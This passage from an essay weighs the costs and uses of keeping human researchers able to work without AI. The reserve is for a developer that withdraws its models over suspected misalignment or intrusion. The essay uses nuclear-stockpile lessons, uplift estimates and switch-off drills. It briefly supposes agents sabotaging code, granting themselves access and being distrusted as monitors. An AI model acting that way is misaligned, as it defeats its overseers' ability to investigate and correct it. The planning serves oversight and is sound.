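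*Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) explains why such related work may not be enough. A nuclear test needs at least 15 specialised groups, and each can practise its own part without learning to work with the others. A scientist at the weapons laboratory Sandia told Steeves that an athlete can't practise 20% of the skills and perform at 100% on the day. An AI developer might have the same difficulty if its data, training and evaluation teams each practised alone.

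A delay of two or three years would be too long for a developer with only days or weeks to investigate a suspect model. But nuclear testing has obstacles that AI research doesn't, such as finding a suitable site, complying with safety rules and replacing equipment that nobody makes any more. A developer's computers would already be running. The most useful lesson is that faster readiness costs more, so a developer should decide how quickly it needs unaided research to start before it sets a budget.

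### Fogbank and what documents leave out

A dormant reserve relies heavily on written instructions. In 2000 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead, which needed a material codenamed Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production plant was gone too, though a small pilot plant remained.

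The agency recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile and consider an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the pilot work lost its funding for a time, and the agency dropped the alternative because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier warhead had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

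In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived a year late, in September 2008. The overrun came to $69 million, made up of $22 million for fixing production, $23 million for developing an alternative and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

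Lost know-how was only one reason the warhead was delayed. The new plant also opened late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO points out that this delay was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. If the plant had opened on time, staff would have had another year and might have relearned the process in time.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, some of the ability to make the weapons could disappear even if the documents survived. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff,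 many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

AI research leaves a much better record than a chemical process, because a researcher can run old training code and see what it does. But the code may not show why a colleague chose one setting over another or which alternatives failed. AI agents could record this, but their notes would be of doubtful value if the developer came to distrust the model that wrote them. A developer that wants usable documents therefore needs people to write or check at least the most important ones, and then to try working from them.

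### The output lost to practice

Rebuilding costs money later, but practice costs output now. Suppose a researcher completes one unit of work a day with AI and 1/*u* units without it, where *u* is the uplift. If they spend a share *f* of their time unaided, their average daily output is (1 − *f*) + *f*/*u*. The share of output lost is therefore

*f*(1 − 1/*u*).

With *f* at 10% and *u* assumed to be 4, the loss is 7.5%. It would be 5% if *u* were 2 and 9% if *u* were 10. The loss can't exceed *f* however good AI becomes, which is also true of the weekly day without AI in *No AI Fridays*, where *f* is 20%.

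The real loss could be smaller if agents carry on with long tasks while the researcher works by hand, or larger if colleagues have to wait for the result. Uplift also varies between people and tasks, so a single value of *u* is only a rough guide.

Under the formula, a rotating reserve and a dedicated one lose the same amount of output if the total unaided time is the same. A developer with 1,000 researchers could have all of them work unaided for 5% of the time, or have 50 of them work unaided permanently. With *u* at 4, either arrangement loses 3.75% of the research output. If each researcher costs an assumed $1 million a year and normally produces output worth exactly that, the loss is $37.5 million a year.

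Hiring 50 extra people instead would add $50 million to the payroll, but their unaided research would be worth $12.5 million on the same assumptions, so the net cost is again $37.5 million. The full $50 million is a cautious estimate because it assumes the reserve produces nothing of value in normal times. An estimate can use either the payroll or the lost output, but adding the two would count the same people twice.

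Salaries could still understate what a company gives up by taking people from other work. If it can't hire more researchers of the same quality, moving a current researcher to the reserve means losing whatever they would have achieved with AI, which might be worth far more than their pay.

### The bill for 50 people

Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, a reserve costing $50 million a year would take about 0.07% of revenue. A reserve also has costs other than salaries.

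Some researchers will want extra pay to give up AI, especially if they fear that their experience will count for less when they look for their next job. An assumed premium of 25% adds $12.5 million. The reserve also needs computing power for its practice experiments. Giving each member constant use of 16 AI chips, at an assumed $3 an hour per chip, costs about $420,000 per person, or $21 million in total. That would pay for small experiments but would not be enough to train a frontier model again.

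The labour that readable code requires depends mainly on how much code the reserve needs. If the essential tools contain 500,000 lines and a person can read 200 lines an hour, one person could read it all in about a year and a half. If 5% of the code changes each month, keeping up would then take 125 hours a month, close to a full-time job. With 20 million lines, both tasks would need 40 times as much labour. A developer can therefore save a lot of labour by keeping a small set of essential tools separate from everything else.

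Besides reading the code, someone has to replace the parts that call a model, such as automated judges and monitors, and keep the replacements working. The table includes ten engineers for all of this work. Every input is an assumption, and the last column compares the total with four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

| Cost per person | 50 researchers | Pay premium | Computing | Ten engineers for code | Yearly total | Share of revenue |
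|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $25 million | $6 million | $21 million | $5 million | $57 million | 0.08% |
| $1 million | $50 million | $13 million | $21 million | $10 million | $94 million | 0.14% |
| $2 million | $100 million | $25 million | $21 million | $20 million | $166 million | 0.24% |
| $5 million | $250 million | $63 million | $21 million | $50 million | $384 million | 0.56% |

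Even the most expensive version costs well under 1% of revenue. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and the $94 million reserve would have increased that loss by about 4%. The company could clearly afford this, though its managers would notice the expense.

A smaller developer would find the same reserve much harder to fund, since it would take more than 9% of an annual revenue of $1 billion. Several small developers could share a reserve, but they would have to let its members see their code, and those members would know each company's systems less well than the company's own staff.

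### When a reserve pays for itself

A low price alone doesn't justify a reserve. Let *p* be the chance of needing it in a given year, *V* the value of having it ready instead of rebuilding, and *C* its yearly cost. The developer should keep it if

*pV* > *C*.

If *p* is 5% and *C* is $50 million, *V* must exceed $1 billion. The next table shows how high *V* must be under other assumptions. The $2 million reserve is dormant, with two people keeping its plans up to date.

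| Yearly cost | 1% chance a year | 5% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $5 billion | $1 billion | $250 million |
| $94 million | $9.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $470 million |

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can estimate well. It should include only withdrawals where no fallback model could do the work, and no leading developer has yet had such a withdrawal. Two people who put *p* at 1% and 20% a year could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions.

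It is also easy to exaggerate *V* by including damage that the company could prevent just by switching the model off. *V* is only what people already in practice would add to that, such as an earlier and more reliable answer about what went wrong.

In some cases, a reserve would not have to do much to save $1 billion. Suppose a company has to withdraw its products as well as its internal models until it understands the fault. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, it would lose about $185 million of revenue a day. A reserve that ended the withdrawal five and a half days sooner would save about $1 billion in revenue. It would save somewhat less in profit, because the company avoids some computing costs while its products are withdrawn.

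If the products stay on sale, the reserve has to save more time. If the company spends $12 billion a year on research and nearly all of this is wasted while its models are off, the reserve would have to bring the models back a month sooner to be worth $1 billion. A group that wrote good papers by hand but didn't shorten the investigation would be worth far less.

The calculation should also allow for failure. If the reserve has only an even chance of shortening the withdrawal, success must be worth $2 billion for *V* to reach $1 billion. Useful everyday work by the reserve reduces its net cost. If its independent checks of research results are worth $25 million a year, the $50 million reserve needs a *V* of only $500 million. RAND preferred to keep designers busy on a real submarine for much the same reason.

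A company calculating whether a reserve is worth its cost will probably leave out most of the harm to other people, so a regulator might reasonably require a reserve that the company would consider a waste of money.

### Dedicated, rotating and dormant reserves compared

The table shows what each form of reserve would cost a developer with 1,000 researchers, again assuming an uplift of 4 and a cost of $1 million per person. In the rotating reserve, everyone works unaided for four weeks a year, which reduces output by 5.8%. This form also needs the same ten engineers to maintain its code.

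| Form | Yearly cost | Realism | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, 50 people | $94 million | High for work by hand, but lower if the group drifts away from the company's current systems | Slow, if members keep up with new methods |
| Rotating, 1,000 people | $68 million | High for current systems, but nobody has done unaided work for long | Partly reversed each year |
| Dormant, plans and lists | $2 million | Low until someone tries to use the plans | Unchecked |

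A rotating reserve is cheaper with fewer people. With 200 researchers instead of 1,000, it costs about $22 million, nearly half of which is for the code. Blocks of four weeks are probably better than one day every fortnight, even though the formula treats equal amounts of time alike. A researcher can fix a bug in a day, but in four weeks they can plan an experiment, write the code, find out why it failed and run it again, which is much closer to what an emergency would require.

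At a 5% yearly chance of being needed, the dormant reserve has to save only $40 million to break even, but the experience in Nevada suggests that it might save nothing. Lists of people go out of date as staff leave, and an untested plan may depend on tools that no longer exist. Every developer should probably have a dormant reserve anyway, if only to record who has worked without AI and which tools still run without a model.

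A large developer might do best to combine the dedicated and rotating forms. Of the 50 places, 20 could go to permanent members and 30 to researchers who join for six months at a time. This would cost about the same as 50 permanent members, but 60 visitors would pass through each year. After five years, up to 300 researchers would have spent six months working without AI, though some would have left the company and others would be rusty. The visitors would bring knowledge of the company's current systems, and the permanent members could help former visitors get back into practice in an emergency. RAND similarly wanted the designers who stayed on at shipyards to act as mentors when the workforce grew again.

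### Exercises with AI switched off

The managers of any reserve will not know whether it works until they turn the models off. Doing this as an exercise is cheap compared with keeping a permanent reserve. On the same assumptions, the company loses about $3 million of output if 100 researchers work without AI for two weeks, or if all 1,000 do so for one day.

The one-day exercise would expose hidden dependence on AI, such as a script that won't start without a model to check its settings. It would also show whether teams that normally communicate through agents can still work together. But people can get through one day by reading papers and postponing anything difficult. The two-week exercise is long enough to show whether they can complete an investigation.

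The longer exercise could work as follows:

1. A small team plants a fault in a copy of the company's training code or data and records exactly what it did.
2. The company gives 100 researchers, including some who would rather not take part, a vague warning of the kind that a real incident might produce.
3. Security staff remove the researchers' access to every generative model, including models built into search tools, code editors and test systems.
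4. Observers note each time work stops because someone needed a model, a missing document or an absent colleague.
5. The researchers report what they think happened, how confident they are and which results they would no longer trust.
6. The organisers compare the report with the planted fault. They also compare the time taken with the target the company set in advance.

As in oversight red-teaming, the company could give other groups the same fault to find. If a group with a fallback model found it sooner than the human reserve did, and made no more mistakes than the reserve, the company would have a good reason to spend its money on fallback models instead.

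During a drill, the company shouldn't switch off the AI monitors that watch its other agents while those agents are running, since that could create a real danger. It should either pause the agents too or leave the monitors running where the participants can't use them. In a real withdrawal, the company might not trust the monitors either, so a more demanding drill would pause the agents and have people check the agents' recent work.

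A surprise exercise is more realistic but more disruptive. A company could announce the month and keep the day secret, so that nobody can finish all the difficult work with AI beforehand. Afterwards, it should fix what failed and repeat the exercise with a second group and a different fault of similar difficulty. If the second group takes as long as the first, the company has probably improved its documents without making its researchers more capable of working without AI.

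## What researchers could achieve without AI

A developer that had withdrawn all its models would need its unaided staff for at least six jobs. In rough order of urgency, they would have to:

1. secure the company's systems
2. find out what the model did
3. check recent results
4. keep essential services running
5. continue alignment research
6. continue capabilities research

This order assumes that the developer suspects misalignment or an intrusion. After an outage, keeping services running would come first.

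### What people can do by hand

Staff would secure the systems by stopping the agents, canceling their passwords and access keys, and copying the logs before anyone could alter them. Security teams did this with ordinary software long before generative AI, and they could probably finish most of it in a day or two. Finding everything the agents could reach would be the hard part, especially if they had set up some of that access themselves.

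Researchers would take much longer to find out what the model did. Ordinary search tools can scan billions of log entries for a known file name, but they can't recognise a suspicious plan described in unexpected words. People would have to start from a lead, such as a file that changed without explanation, and work backwards. With full computing power, they could run the suspect model thousands of times in isolation to study it, without using it as an assistant. Outsiders could share the work. For example, METR published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents reasoned and collaborated in the Hugging Face attack.

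To check a result without AI, a researcher can rerun a small experiment in hours. But faulty code will produce the same wrong result again, so someone would also have to write a separate scoring script. A small team might check dozens of results this way but not thousands, and it should start with any that a pending decision depends on.

Training clusters, data storage and security alerts run largely on conventional software, which can restart many failed jobs automatically. People can deal with familiar faults but would struggle with one in a system that agents had recently rewritten, and they might do better to shut down any systems the company could spare.

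Alignment researchers could still train small models, study their internal workings and design tests, as they did before they had agents. They might lose less than other researchers, because much of their work depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did in METR's November tests. But experiments need code, so experimental alignment work would slow down as much as other research.

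Capabilities research needs similar skills, but a company in this position could postpone it without making anyone less safe. The argument that people are too slow also applies most strongly to capabilities research.

### How much AI speeds researchers up

Published estimates of uplift at Anthropic differ by more than a factor of two. The highest comes from its own staff, whose median answer in a March 2026 survey was 4x (Kwa 2026). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that this is too high and that employees who had thought about the matter in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x.

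Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimates uplift from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and code output has since risen by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, *U* is about 2.8. The estimate falls to around 2 if AI code takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

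METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the progress of the whole company, which depends on computing power as well as labour. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration it found, roughly a doubling, was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kwa quotes a rough formula from Greenblatt in which overall speed is proportional to

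*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power. Under this formula, a speed-up of 1.7 from labour alone requires about 2.6 times as much labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate.

The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

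### Why surveys and experiments disagree

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Researchers' estimates of how much faster they work with AI may also not measure what a developer needs to know, which is how much less valuable their work would be without it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Researchers who can get an interactive dashboard in minutes will ask for one, even if it adds little to the project. Making it by hand would have taken days, so it counts as a large gain in speed, but without AI they would not have made it. METR's own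 employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

Poor survey design can add to the problem. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Experiments, by contrast, probably understate the uplift from AI, partly because people who rely on AI drop out of them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) also report that they could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. Many researchers at a leading AI developer now work this way, so a trial that can't time them misses the people whose uplift matters most.

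A newer method compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This gives a rough idea of what researchers would lose on such a task if they fell back on the older model, but not of what they would lose with no model at all. To find that out, METR has suggested taking AI tools away from some survey respondents for a month.

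### Six months of unaided work

If uplift is *u*, then *T* months of unaided work produce as much as *T*/*u* months with AI. Six months of unaided work would therefore produce as much as 1.5 months with AI at an uplift of 4, or 2.4 months at Kwa's figure of 2.5.

This calculation is too generous if AI also does work that people could not do in any reasonable time, such as Claude's review of millions of transcripts for Anthropic. Let *x* be the share of AI-assisted output that consists of such work, and let *u* measure only the speed-up on tasks that people can do. If agents do the extra work in the background, taking none of the researchers' time, the yield of unaided work falls to

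*T*(1 − *x*)/*u*.

With *u* at 4 and *x* assumed to be 25%, six months of unaided work would yield about as much as five weeks of AI-assisted work. With *x* at 50%, it would yield about as much as three weeks.

An average can also hide projects that would fail completely, because a project with one step that only AI can do cannot be finished without it. Researchers would have to redesign such a project, perhaps by reading a random sample of transcripts and accepting a less certain answer. But they might hardly miss some of the lost work. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes a 2025 survey in which Anthropic's staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done.

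The table shows how many months of work with AI would produce as much as six months of work without it. The last column applies Greenblatt's formula to the whole company, assuming that all its researchers keep working and that it has the same computing power as before.

| Uplift | Researchers' output | Output if people can't do a quarter of the work | Company's overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
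| 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.7 |

The last column is higher because a company that loses its AI labour still has its computers. How much they would make up for the loss is uncertain. Losing AI labour would hardly matter if computing power were the only constraint on research. But Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour roughly doubled Anthropic's progress without computing power becoming a bottleneck, so losing that labour should slow research.

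A small reserve could continue very little of the company's research. For example, if AI makes researchers four times as productive, 50 of the company's 1,000 researchers working unaided for six months would do the equivalent of 75 person-months of AI-assisted work. The full staff would normally do that much in a little over two days. Extra computing power would help the reserve somewhat, but 50 people can design and interpret only a limited number of experiments.

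An uplift of 10 may not be far off. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI researchers will become so capable in 2027 that a company would rather have them and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

### Skilled people and unfamiliar code

These figures assume that researchers can start work at once. The main obstacle would probably be code they had never read.

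*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how quickly AI can produce a large amount of code. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. In May 2026, Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which at its peak used about 64 copies of Claude at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it by hand.

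One person reading an assumed 300 lines an hour would need about 1,780 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read the 535,000 lines of Zig. At 200 lines an hour, it would take 67 weeks. The Rust version is longer, at about 780,000 lines, though that count may include comments, which the Zig count excludes. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than four hours to read one minute of that output.

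Bun is an easy case because, according to Sumner, the new code follows the old so closely that anyone who understands one can understand the other. Bun also already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and the team skipped or deleted none of the tests. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, mostly where a line looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a single line carried out an operation and checked that it had worked. The finished Rust program left out such checks to run faster, so the operation stopped happening. A person who knew the old code well could easily miss that fault when reading the new code.

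Research code that agents write from scratch has no older version that people know, and its tests may be much weaker. Skilled people who had never worked with it would have to start a withdrawal by reading it, which would take about eight weeks if each of them had to read 100,000 lines. They would achieve almost nothing in a two-week emergency. In a six-month withdrawal they would have about 18 weeks left for research, and at an uplift of 4 they would get as much done in that time as in four and a half weeks with AI.

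Ten people could divide up the original Bun code and read all of it in four and a half weeks, but each would know only a tenth of it, and a fault might lie in how two parts work together. Programmers usually fix ordinary bugs without reading all the code, by following the error message to the part that failed, but sabotage may not produce an error message.

### A smaller set of tools that people maintain

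A developer could avoid much of this reading by keeping a small set of research tools that people write and maintain themselves. The tools would need to load data, train a small model, run and score tests, and search logs. Assuming they came to 30,000 lines, a newcomer could read them all in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks full-time. Agents would not have permission to change them. Reserve members would regularly repeat important experiments with them, so that they noticed when the results began to differ from those of the main tools.

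Keeping this much code readable would add little to a reserve's cost, but the tools could not train a frontier model, so researchers might miss a fault that appears only in large models. The tools would also run on the same operating systems and cluster software as everything else, and agents might have altered that software. They would be a poor basis for a full research programme, but they are probably still worth having for investigating a suspect model, because a few simple measurements that people understand are better evidence than many they don't.

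A cheaper alternative is to preserve the last version of each important tool that people knew well. Bun's last Zig version still exists, for example, so an engineer could run it alongside the Rust version and look for differences. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs found in the Zig one, so many differences would be harmless, and someone would have to separate the improvements from the faults. An old research tool would also become less useful as methods changed.

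### More output than people can read

Good tools don't reduce the amount of past work that might need checking. Lermen imagines AI agents that write about 10,000 times as much in a day as 1,000 people can read in that time. A reserve of 50 people would need about 550 years to read one day's output. Lermen projects that the ratio for 1,000 readers will grow to about a million to one by September 2030 if the number of agents rises in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. The projection leaves out improvements in software, which would increase the ratio further.

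However, most of that text is working material that nobody needs to keep. In Sumner's project, Claude generated 690 million tokens to produce about 780,000 lines of code. If we assume that a line averages ten tokens, only about 1% of the output ended up in the finished program. If the same were true of research, the gap for 1,000 readers would shrink from about 10,000 to about 100, or rather more because people read code more slowly than prose. They still couldn't read everything, but the backlog would stop growing once the company had stopped its agents.

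With the models withdrawn, people would have to decide what to read without asking an AI for a summary. To prepare for this, a developer could use conventional software while its models are still working to record which agent changed which file, when, and for what task, and store the record where agents can't edit it. Investigators could then trace everything that contributed to a given safety test and ignore the rest.

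### When a small reserve is useful

A small reserve is useful when it has a narrow question whose answer will affect a decision, such as whether to abandon a training run or release a model. Its members must be able to read the relevant code in time. Ten people who spend half of a two-week investigation reading could cover about 120,000 lines at 300 lines an hour. That is plenty for a small set of tools and the records of one experiment, but it is less than a quarter of the original Bun code. They would also need access to the logs and computers from the first day, since waiting a week for permission would use up half their time.

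A reserve has no practical use if the company expects it to keep the whole research programme going, if its members have never worked with the systems they would have to investigate, or if their tools stop working without a model. The same is true if the suspect work is spread through so much code that nobody can tell which parts matter. Even a well-prepared group would make no difference if managers intended to turn the model back on by a fixed date whatever the investigation found.
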